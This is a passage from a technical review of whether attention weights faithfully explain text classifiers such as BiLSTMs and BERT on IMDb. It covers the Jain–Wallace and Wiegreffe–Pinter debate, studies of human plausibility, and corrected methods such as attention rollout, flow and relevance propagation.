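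"Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models" measures how similar an LSTM's hidden states are by their conicity, which is the average cosine similarity between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. It was 0.69 for an LSTM trained on IMDb, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions. A weighted average of such similar vectors is much the same whatever the weights are, so shuffled or adversarial attention weights have little effect on the prediction.

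Mohankumar and colleagues then tested whether changing the hidden states would improve attention. They trained a second LSTM with a penalty on conicity, which reduced conicity to 0.08 on IMDb. Across their datasets, the predictions of networks trained this way became sensitive to shuffled attention weights, and the weights agreed better with gradients. Since the penalty acts on the similarity of the hidden states, this is good evidence that the similarity helped cause the earlier results.

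The penalty lowered accuracy on IMDb by about one point, from 89.49% to 88.54%. A network in the same comparison that used no context reached 88.29%, so the penalty removed most of the small advantage that context had provided on this dataset. At least on the two-class reviews, attention became more informative in a network that was hardly more accurate than one that ignores word order.

### Transformers

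The 2019 experiments do not cover transformers such as BERT, and Serrano and Smith say that multi-headed attention might behave differently. Later deletion tests on IMDb suggest that raw attention ranks words poorly in transformers too. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) deletes tokens from the input of a transformer classifier, starting with those that a method ranks highest, and scores the method by how far the prediction falls. Raw attention scored 0.272 and the paper's own method scored 0.738, so attention ranked the tokens less well. However, the text left after deletion is unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

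Dangal and Shakya directly changed the attention in transformers that predict the next word, rather than in sentiment classifiers. They raised the pre-softmax attention scores of function words and punctuation, which increased the average attention on these tokens by 16 to 24% at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, appeared to get worse in the larger one, and showed mixed effects in a fourth model. Yet replacing or inserting such tokens did affect predictions in some of the models. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain rather than how much attention they receive.

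## The case that attention weights can be one valid explanation

The best-known reply to Jain and Wallace is Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They object to the experiments that swapped in other attention weights, and they ran four tests of their own on the same kind of network. As the double negative in their title suggests, they argue that Jain and Wallace have not ruled out attention as an explanation, which is weaker than claiming that it is one.

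### Weights that no network computed

One of their two arguments is that attention weights are not free-standing numbers that a researcher can exchange at will. Premise by premise, it goes roughly like this:

1. A heatmap is interesting because training produced the weights. The network learned to give "waste" a high weight in reviews like this one.
2. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the layers around it, so each part works properly only with the others.
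3. Jain and Wallace replace the computed weights with numbers from a shuffle or a search.
4. The result is no longer the trained network, and nobody has shown that any trained network would compute those weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the swapped weights are not an equally valid alternative explanation. They would be one only if a network computed them itself for every review.

This is a good objection to the idea that adversarial weights describe the network's behaviour as well as the original ones do. It is less effective if the question is whether the label depended on the high weight at "waste". To answer that, a researcher can change the weight and look at the output, whether or not the network would ever compute the new value. (Cutting a wire to see whether a lamp goes out is informative, even though wires rarely cut themselves.)

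### One explanation among several

The other argument has the motto "existence does not entail exclusivity":

1. People offer attention weights as *an* explanation of a prediction, not as the only possible one.
2. Many different weighted averages of the same hidden states can lead to the same prediction.
3. The network still computed one particular average.
4. Other averages that would have given the same prediction therefore don't make a description of this one false.

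Suppose a review calls a film both "awful" and "a waste of time", and the network puts nearly all the weight on "waste", where the hidden state strongly favours a negative label. The prediction then came from that position, even if the same weight on "awful" would have had the same effect. A reader of the heatmap can conclude that the evidence came through that position, but not that the label would change without "waste". This argument establishes only that a heatmap can be a true explanation even when different weights would have produced the same prediction. Showing that a particular heatmap is true requires other evidence, because the heatmap doesn't show which label a hidden state favours.

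Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the search was almost bound to succeed, because in an average IMDb review it can adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number. It also handles each review separately, so over the 4,356 test reviews it can adjust about 780,000 weights independently, whereas a real attention layer has to compute all of them with one set of parameters. The search has less freedom in question answering on news articles, where the network chooses among many possible answers, and Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights did change the output considerably there.

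### Uniform weights and new random seeds

In the slides for their talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter list three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation. The network should need attention to perform well, the weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should still be useful in a model that ignores context. Their tests use the BiLSTM and the data of Jain and Wallace. These are the F1 scores on IMDb for the tests of need and of usefulness without context:

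| Network | Source of the attention weights | F1 on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Learned | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM | Uniform | 0.879 |
| Word-by-word model | Uniform | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model | Learned by the model itself | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model | Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model | Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the network needs attention by training a BiLSTM that gives every token the same weight. Its score on IMDb was 2.3 points lower than with learned attention. On two sets of news articles the loss was under one point, and they dropped both from the later tests, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a plain average works just as well on a task, finding that shuffled weights also work there is not evidence against attention in tasks where it matters. They kept IMDb, though its loss was small compared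 with the seven-point loss for diabetes diagnoses.

For IMDb, this result supports the critics more than the defenders. A BiLSTM can classify nearly all of these reviews equally well without learning which positions to emphasise. The ordinary BiLSTM may still rely on its weights, even though a differently trained network manages without them.

Jain and Wallace reported how far adversarial weights can diverge from the original ones, but not how much weights vary between ordinary training runs. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters. The weights were surprisingly stable on single sentences from film reviews. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between runs that the adversarial ones seemed less remarkable.

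The paper plots this variation for IMDb but does not give a number. It reports a related figure for a second BiLSTM, trained only to reproduce the first one's predictions, with no reward for different weights. The second model's weights had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.043 from the original weights, out of a maximum of 0.69. Training on IMDb therefore seems to produce similar heatmaps each time, which suggests that the weights are not arbitrary. But the low baseline also means that normal variation cannot explain the large divergences of adversarial weights.

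### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

The test most favourable to attention uses the weights outside the BiLSTM. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a model that processes each word without access to its neighbours and takes a weighted average of the results. They set the weights for each review in advance and kept them fixed during both training and testing.

The word-by-word model scored 0.905 on IMDb with the BiLSTM's weights, compared with 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.888 with weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it did about as well as the BiLSTM. The order was the same on all four datasets in this test. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the weights measure each word's importance in a way that is useful beyond the network that computed them. The results are good evidence that a BiLSTM does not spread its attention over a review more or less at random.

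The adversarial weights in the last row of the table come from a BiLSTM that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to weight words differently from the ordinary one. As a guide, they scored 0.700, which is worse than no guidance and close to the 0.67 from calling every review positive. The adversarial network itself scored 0.905, so its weights worked well with its own hidden states and badly with single words. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the network learned less about the data. It could also mean that the network put its evidence into hidden states at uninformative words. In that case, its heatmap might correctly show which positions it used and still be a bad guide to which words matter.

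This possibility limits what the guide test can show. The test measures whether the weights fall on words that indicate sentiment by themselves, but the BiLSTM's prediction may not have depended on those words.

Another difficulty is that the guided model receives, at test time, weights from a network that has processed the whole review. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn that explanations available at test time can leak the answer. In an extreme case, the network could put all the weight on a full stop in positive reviews and on a comma in negative ones. A word-by-word model would learn this code and score very well, though the heatmaps would be useless. Nothing suggests that the ordinary BiLSTM does this, but some of the gain from 0.888 to 0.905 may come from hints about the label rather than a better choice of words.

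### A whole network trained to weight words differently

The last test is what the argument about swapped weights demands. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second BiLSTM, $a$, to match the predictions of the ordinary one, $b$, while computing attention weights as different as possible. For each review, training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

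The first term is the total variation distance between the predictions. With two labels, it is the absolute difference between the two networks' probabilities of a positive label. The second term rewards different weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Because one set of parameters has to serve all the reviews, the network cannot pick convenient weights for each review separately. The results on IMDb include these:

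| $\lambda$ | F1 | Average change in probability | Average divergence of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.043 |
| 0.0004 | 0.906 | 0.015 | 0.202 |
| 0.0008 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.022 | 0.615 |
| 0.005 | 0.888 | 0.038 | 0.691 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasise the third row, where the divergence is 0.405 and F1 does not fall. They compare it with the search by Jain and Wallace, which reached larger divergences while changing predictions less, and call the earlier result "a considerable exaggeration". Their example is a review that praises brilliant and moving performances. The search moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still gave several words a weight above 0.1.

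The fourth row fits the defenders' case less well. At a divergence of 0.615, almost nine tenths of the maximum, the adversary whose weights were such a poor guide classified reviews as well as the ordinary BiLSTM. Its probabilities differed from the BiLSTM's by only about two percentage points on average. Even at almost the maximum divergence, F1 was 0.888, higher than with uniform weights. A researcher can therefore find a consistent adversary on IMDb with ordinary training. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results, plotted as changes in prediction against changes in attention, support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

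The defenders can still reply that the adversary is a different network with its own hidden states. Its existence proves that two classifiers can make nearly the same predictions with very different heatmaps, but not that the ordinary BiLSTM's heatmap is a wrong explanation of that model's predictions.

### What counts as an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter think much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "explanation". Some researchers accept a plausible reconstruction of a decision, much as people justify their own past actions with a story that may not match what went on in their brains. By that standard, a second good story does no harm to the first, and the only way to evaluate a heatmap is to ask people. Jain and Wallace did not do so. (Wiegreffe and Pinter didn't either, and list it as future work.)

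Jain and Wallace's stricter standard requires an explanation to identify the tokens responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that exclusivity is a sensible requirement under this standard, and they advise caution to anyone seeking the one true explanation in attention weights. In a later summary for general readers, *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2020), they warn against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and recommend testing each task separately.

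Their defence of attention as a faithful explanation is therefore modest. Attention might still do well as a plausible explanation, and researchers can measure plausibility by comparing heatmaps with the words people choose.

### Whether attention picks the passages that people pick

Researchers have compared attention weights with human judgments in several ways. One is to correlate the weights with heatmaps that people make by hand. Sen and colleagues did this in a 2020 study, according to Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*. Another is to show people the highlighted text and ask for their opinion.

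Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) did the latter in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* They used 2,000 film reviews, though not those of the 2011 IMDb dataset. People had marked the passages that supported the label in 1,800 of them. Their convolutional network builds a vector for each sentence and applies attention to the sentences. Crowdworkers saw two copies of a review, each with three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label.

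| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention against random sentences | 57% | 16% | 27% |
| Weights trained on human markings against ordinary attention | 43% | 20% | 36% |

Ordinary attention clearly beat chance, but it often ranked sentences about the plot above sentences of opinion. In one negative review, it ranked a sentence about characters selling drugs first and one that called the film awful third. Training the weights on passages people had marked made the highlights more convincing.

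People do not always agree with each other either, which limits how closely any heatmap can match them. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for a dataset of short film-review sentences and 0.46 for hate speech, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the film sentences, two annotators checked highlights that a language model had proposed, which may have raised their agreement. They also had to agree on only three words on average. People would probably differ more about which words to mark in a full IMDb review, where the reviewer may state a verdict several times.

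Most of this evidence concerns networks with a single attention layer. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, used BiLSTMs because their preliminary experiments on models like BERT gave "little hope" of finding one layer or head with plausible weights. They also found that more layers of context made attention less plausible. If that holds for IMDb, a heatmap from one of BERT's 144 matrices is less likely to be plausible than one from a single-layer network, even though plausibility is the easier of the two standards to meet.

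Attention that resembles human attention isn't always a sign of a better model, either. The 2020 paper *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* recorded the eye movements of 23 people as they answered questions about film plots. It found that greater similarity to human gaze went with better performance in recurrent and convolutional networks, but not in XLNet, the transformer that performed best.

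### Whether heatmaps help people

A heatmap could be useful because it can help people learn to predict what a classifier will do. Pruthi and colleagues tested this on IMDb with a BERT classifier that had about 93.5% accuracy. They gave 30 crowdworkers 60 reviews each. The workers saw highlights on 40 of the reviews and had to guess BERT's label for the other 20 without them. Half of the reviews were ones BERT had misclassified, so that workers could not succeed just by judging the sentiment themselves.

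Workers who had seen attention highlights guessed correctly 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME and 75% for randomly chosen words. The differences were not statistically significant. The study found no sign that attention highlights helped, but it had so few workers that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In the same paper, attention did much better when the learners were other networks. Pruthi and colleagues trained student networks to imitate BERT's labels, marking the most important 10% of tokens in the training reviews but not in the test reviews, which prevents the leak that is possible in the guide test. With 1,000 training reviews, a BERT student matched the original classifier on 91.5% of the test reviews when trained without marks, 92.6% with marks from integrated gradients and 93.9% with marks from attention. Attention scored highest in all four comparisons with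 BERT students, and it also helped BiLSTM students, including some that had no attention layer.

This is probably the best evidence on IMDb that attention in a transformer carries useful information, but it is weaker evidence that the information is about the classifier. Since BERT was nearly always right, learning to imitate it is almost the same as learning to recognise sentiment, and any marks that point to sentiment words should help with that. In another experiment, Pruthi and colleagues used film reviews that people had labelled and marked. With 600 reviews, the human marks raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, though they contain no information about how any network works.

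Studies of other tasks have found little benefit for users. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each with the help of a transformer. The word highlights showed the last layer's attention, averaged over the heads, which is also a popular way to make BERT heatmaps. The experts rated these highlights around 3 out of 5 at best, but rated the predicted probability above 4 on average. For systematic reviews, they gave background shading an average of 2.58 and bars under the words 1.75. Both displays used the same kind of attention weights, so people's ratings depend partly on graphic design.

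A convincing heatmap can also mislead. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), people predicted whether a program would correctly answer a question about an image. They were right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer whenever the map highlighted a relevant part of the image, but the program could still answer incorrectly.

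Highlighting individual words may be the wrong format for some tasks. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a program that detects fake reviews. One highlighted words using an attribution method other than attention, and the other was a short text written by a language model. People found the text easier to understand, more satisfying and more persuasive. They note that word highlights suit sentiment classification better, because particular words indicate the label, so their result may not apply to IMDb. The result also concerns what people prefer, and a persuasive explanation of either kind can be unfaithful to the model.

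### Why agreement with people does not establish faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement applies here too. People mark words for their own reasons, so their marks would be the same for any network, and the comparison does not use the classifier's prediction.

A simple rule can produce a fairly plausible heatmap without running the classifier. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) found a reasonable correlation between a simple heuristic and human markings on pairs of sentences. Nguyen and colleagues describe a related rule that favours nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up more than half of the words that people marked in a set of restaurant reviews.

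Researchers can also train a network's attention to match the words that people marked. Nguyen and colleagues did this by adding a term to a BiLSTM's training objective that rewards high weights on those words. On the restaurant reviews and on hate speech, the heatmaps became more plausible and classification performance stayed about the same. The network may have come to rely more on the marked words, or it may still use much the same evidence as before, but hold it in different hidden states. Agreement with people cannot show which happened. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) nevertheless treats the words with the highest attention from [CLS] as the model's "rationale" for its decision.

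Agreement has some value when the network wasn't trained to produce it. An ordinary BiLSTM learns from labels alone, so if it gives high weights to words such as "waste", the most likely reason is that doing so helped it predict labels in training. This fits the results of the guide test. But the agreement supports a general claim about the sort of words the network found useful, while a heatmap is about one review. The network may have learned to weight "waste" heavily and still have based its label for that review on something else.

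Classifiers also respond to words that people don't mark as reasons for a label. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured how confident several transformers were in the correct label when given either the full text or only the words people had marked. Across six datasets, including one of film-review snippets, BERT tended to be more confident with the full text, which suggests that the unmarked words helped it, while ModernBERT tended to be less confident, as if those words interfered. Isolated words are unusual inputs, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, if unmarked words can raise or lower a model's confidence, a heatmap that matched the human marks perfectly would leave out part of what the prediction depended on.

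*Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) still uses words that people marked as critical to sentiment as "ground truth" for attention, and counts a closer match to those words as greater interpretability. This is a reasonable measure of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

The two standards conflict most clearly when the classifier makes a mistake. Strout and colleagues examined a few reviews that their networks had misclassified and noticed that ordinary attention tended to highlight sentences supporting the correct label. A person would probably have chosen similar sentences, but those sentences do not explain why the network predicted the opposite label.

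## The case that attention weights must be corrected before they are read

Critics and defenders of attention argued mainly about the weights as they come out of the softmax. A third group of researchers thinks these weights are incomplete, because each is one factor in a longer calculation and a heatmap of weights leaves out the rest. They think this omission is why the weights did badly in the tests of 2019, and that a score that restores the missing parts can explain a prediction. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, states their starting point: "A naive attention map is therefore not automatically an explanation."

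### One attention head and three words

Suppose a single attention head processes a text of three words, "film", "dull" and "charming", and its output goes directly to the logit. Each word has an attention weight $\alpha$ and a position logit $c$, which is the logit the classifier would produce if that word had all the weight.

| Word | Weight $\alpha$ | Position logit $c$ | Contribution $\alpha c$ | Logit without the word |
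|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| dull | 0.25 | −2 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| charming | 0.15 | +4 | +0.60 | −0.59 |

The contributions add up to a logit of 0.1, so the label is only just positive. A heatmap of the weights would shade "film" darkest and "charming" lightest. Yet removing "film" and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 changes the logit to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the label stays positive. Removing "charming" in the same way changes the logit to −0.5/0.85 = −0.59, and the label flips. Ranking the words by the size of their contributions exactly reverses their order in the heatmap.

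The obvious correction is to display $\alpha c$ instead of $\alpha$. Serrano and Smith made much the same correction for networks with one attention layer when they ranked items by weight times gradient. Removing items in that order flipped labels sooner than removing them in order of weight alone.

Even words' exact contributions to the actual logit don't perfectly predict how it would change if a word were removed. Removing "dull" moves the logit by 0.70 and removing "charming" moves it by 0.69, although "charming" has the larger contribution. Removing "film", which contributes nothing, still moves the logit by 0.15 because its weight passes to the other two words.

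In BERT, one cannot look up $c$ directly, because the outputs of 144 heads pass through further layers before they reach the label. Each correction relies on its own assumptions about what happens in those layers.

### The exact formulas for a one-layer classifier

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer with $K$ heads, which is simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model accepts up to 256 tokens. A linear layer turns each head's output at [CLS] into a number, and the logit is the average of these numbers. They trained the model on the two-class IMDb dataset, with 20,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for validation and the usual 25,000 for testing.

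For this network, they derived the gradient of the logit $f$ with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_t^{(i)}\left[\big(W_\ell^{(i)}W_v^{(i)}\big)^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell^{(i)}\big(v_t^{(i)}-\bar v^{(i)}\big)\,\big(W_k^{(i)}\big)^{\top}q^{(i)}\right]$$

Here $W_v$ turns the embedding into a value $v_t$, $W_k$ turns it into a key of length $d$, and $q$ is the [CLS] query. $W_\ell$ is the part of the final linear layer for that head, and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the values.

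The formula has two terms because an embedding affects the logit through both the token's value and its key. The first term holds the attention weights fixed and measures how a small change to the embedding changes the value, which $W_\ell$ converts into a change in the logit. The second term covers the key, through which the embedding also changes the token's weight. This affects the logit only if the token's value differs from the average, hence the factor $v_t-\bar v$.

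Both terms contain $\alpha_t$. Lopardo and colleagues point out that this can partly explain why gradients and attention weights correlate, at least in a one-layer network. A heatmap of the weights omits everything inside the brackets.

The link to the three-word example becomes clearer with gradient times input. For a single head with logit $z$, multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives

$$e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\big[c_t+s_t\,(c_t-z)\big],$$

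where $s_t$ is the token's attention score before the softmax. The first part, $\alpha_t c_t$, is the contribution in the table. The second part adjusts for the token's effect on the weights.

Lopardo and colleagues also derived what LIME would report. In their setting, LIME puts a placeholder wherever it leaves a word out. With many samples and a long review, the score of word $j$ in a network with one head is approximately

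$$\beta_j\approx\frac32\sum_{t:\,\text{token } t \text{ is } j}\big(\alpha_t c_t-\tilde\alpha_t\tilde c_t\big).$$

The tildes mark the weight and the position logit that the placeholder would have in the word's position. With several heads, the score is the average over them. A word's score is therefore a constant times the difference between its contribution and the placeholder's. If the placeholder contributes nothing, LIME's scores are proportional to the words' contributions.

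The proof assumes that no word in the review repeats and that the attention scores stay within fixed bounds. Each contribution then shrinks roughly as $1/T_{\max}$ as the network's maximum length $T_{\max}$ grows. For a review of $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$ words, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the error shrinks faster, as the larger of $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ and $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$. Real reviews repeat words, but the formula matched LIME's output closely on a negative IMDb review with 99 tokens and 71 distinct words. Over the whole test set, the average distance between the predicted and actual vectors of scores was 0.808, which is hard to judge without knowing how large the scores usually are.

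Both formulas also show that the sign missing from attention weights comes from the values and the final layer. Taking the average or maximum of the weights over heads can't restore it. In an example sentence from Lopardo and colleagues, every method they tried gave "questionable" a high score, but only LIME and gradient times input marked it as negative. The attention heatmaps ranked "popular" highest.

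These formulas apply only to a one-layer network with no feed-forward part or residual connection, where each value comes from a single token that hasn't yet mixed with its neighbours. Lopardo and colleagues warn that errors could build up over several layers. They also trained a version with six layers and six heads, which reached 82.22% accuracy on IMDb, less than the linear word-based classifier of 2011. On one negative review, LIME's scores had a correlation of −0.42 with the average attention in the first layer, or 0.67 if the scores' signs are ignored. One review is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that attention can reflect the strength of a word's influence without showing its direction.

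Lopardo and colleagues conclude that attribution methods provide more insight than attention weights. Supporters of corrected attention can accept their formulas without accepting that conclusion, and use them to identify what the weights omit and a correction should restore.

### Weighting by the size of the value vector

The simplest correction adds the length of the vector that each weight applies to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head at position $i$ as

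$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=\big(xW^V+b^V\big)W^O,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce its value, and $W^O$ projects the value back to full size. They replace the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with $\lVert\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\rVert$, the length of the vector that position $j$ actually adds to the sum. If a large weight applies to a tiny vector, the score is low.

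They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages with a pretrained BERT not fine-tuned for sentiment. Within a head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average. The correction was largest for special tokens such as [SEP], whose large weights mostly applied to short vectors. For ordinary words, length and weight were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06.

Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore seems to play down common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. If this also holds after fine-tuning, a norm-weighted heatmap of an IMDb review would give less emphasis to words like "the" and more to unusual ones.

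Kobayashi and colleagues compared the two scores with human judgments in machine translation, where people had marked which German word corresponds to which English word. The norm-based scores recovered these pairs more accurately. This suggests that the vector lengths carry useful information, but matching words between languages is a different task from explaining a classifier's label.

In the three-word example, the norm-based scores would be 0, 0.5 and 0.6. They correctly rank "film" last, but they make "dull" and "charming" seem alike, because a vector's length doesn't show whether it pushes the logit up or down. In BERT, where vectors have 768 dimensions, a long vector may change something that the label doesn't depend on, such as information about the film's genre. The score also leaves out the residual connection, the feed-forward network and all the later layers, and a researcher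 still has to choose which layer to display.

### Combining the layers with rollout and flow

Weighting by length also does nothing about the mixing of words in BERT's earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced two ways to trace attention back to the input tokens. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and adding the residual connection:

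$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I .$$

Here $W_l$ is the averaged attention matrix of layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the content that each position keeps. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer down to the first:

$$\tilde A=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1 .$$

The [CLS] row of the product gives a score for every input token.

Suppose an encoder has two layers. In the second, [CLS] gives all its attention to "film". In the first, "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "charming" and 0.2 to itself, while [CLS] gives all its attention to itself. A heatmap of the last layer shows only "film". Rollout, which includes the residual connections, attributes half of the final [CLS] vector to "film", and 0.4 of that half to "charming". The final scores are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for "charming", 0.3 for "film" and 0.5 for [CLS] itself.

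Attention flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from [CLS] to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, so "charming" gets 0.4 and "film" gets 0.5. Flow tends to spread its scores over more tokens than rollout does, and it is much slower. Rollout's running time grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens, and flow's grows with the square of that product. For BERT with a full window of 512 tokens, rollout takes roughly 3 million steps and flow takes 10 trillion, ignoring constant factors.

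Rollout and flow both did well on a grammar task in which a six-layer transformer decides whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Abnar and Zuidema replaced the input tokens one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the prediction changed. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

The improvement nearly disappeared for sentiment. Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with input gradients in a fine-tuned DistilBERT, using 100 sentences from film reviews. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Rollout and flow may suit the grammar task better because a single noun usually determines the answer, while many words in a review affect the label. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the methods rest on many simplifying assumptions.

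Rollout accounts for the mixing between layers but uses only attention weights and a fixed share for the residual connection. It leaves out the values, feed-forward networks, differences between heads and final classifier. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens and can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. Two contributions that cancel in the network both increase a token's rollout score.

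Multiplying many layers can also blur the result. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient,

$$\kappa(R)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j\lvert R_{ij}-R_{kj}\rvert ,$$

which is the largest difference between any two rows of the rollout matrix $R$. If $\kappa$ is close to 0, all the rows are nearly the same. The [CLS] row then shows little about [CLS] in particular, because every other position has almost the same scores. In transformers that they trained to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, the rows became more alike with depth.

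They did not test text classifiers, so whether this happens in BERT on IMDb is an open question worth checking before anyone treats a rollout heatmap as showing what information reached [CLS]. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to describe how attention mixes positions, and say it should not count as a faithful explanation of the whole model.

### Adding gradients and relevance

A score can show which words favoured a particular label only if it depends on that label. Chefer and colleagues make their scores label-specific by combining attention with gradients and relevance propagation.

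Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score for a label and divides it among the vectors of the previous layer, then among those of the layer before, until it reaches the input. For a linear layer, the basic rule gives input $j$ the relevance

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{a_{ji}}{a_i}\,R_i .$$

Here $a_{ji}$ is the amount that input $j$ adds to output $i$, and $a_i$ is the total that all the inputs add to it. Each input therefore gets a share proportional to what it added. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation, meaning the relevances in every layer add up to the logit.

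Transformers make it difficult to divide relevance among inputs. A residual connection adds two vectors, and if their corresponding entries are 1,001 and −1,000, a relevance of 1 splits into 1,001 and −1,000, which have the right sum but are useless individually. When attention weights are multiplied by values, the ordinary rule for dividing relevance no longer preserves the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the relevances in both cases to keep them bounded and restore the sum.

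Their method then has four steps:

1. Choose a label and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight.
2. Propagate relevance from that score back to every attention weight.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each weight, replace negative products with zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix and multiply the layers together, as in rollout.

In symbols, with $H$ heads and the $B$ layers numbered from the output backwards,

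$$\bar A^{(b)}=I+\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{(b,h)}\odot R^{(b,h)}\right)^{+},\qquad C=\bar A^{(1)}\bar A^{(2)}\cdots\bar A^{(B)} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and the plus sign means that only positive values remain. The heatmap is the [CLS] row of $C$.

Unlike rollout, this method accounts for the label, the differing importance of heads and, through the relevance scores, the parts of the network outside attention. But its heatmaps leave out words that oppose the chosen label. In the three-word example, a heatmap for the positive label would highlight only "charming", and one for the negative label would highlight only "dull". A viewer who saw only the first heatmap wouldn't learn that the decision was close.

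Chefer and colleagues tested the method with BERT on 2,000 film reviews (not the 2011 IMDb dataset) in which people had marked the evidence. It matched those markings better than rollout and raw attention did, whether each method highlighted 10 tokens or 80, which is evidence of plausibility. Their better evidence on faithfulness comes from photographs. When they masked the most relevant pixels first, accuracy fell faster with their method than with the alternatives. The area under the accuracy curve was 17.0, compared with 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention (lower is better).

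### Splitting the credit between weights and values

Relevance propagation must divide credit between an attention weight and the value it multiplies. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this. One, CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats the weights as fixed and gives all the relevance to the values. For the three-word head, this returns exactly the contributions 0, −0.5 and +0.6. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks.

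AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance equally. If $O=AV$ is the output of a head with attention matrix $A$ and values $V$, the rules are, apart from a small term that prevents division by zero,

$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{jp},\qquad R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}R_{jp}.$$

Another rule passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the scores $Z$ that produced them:

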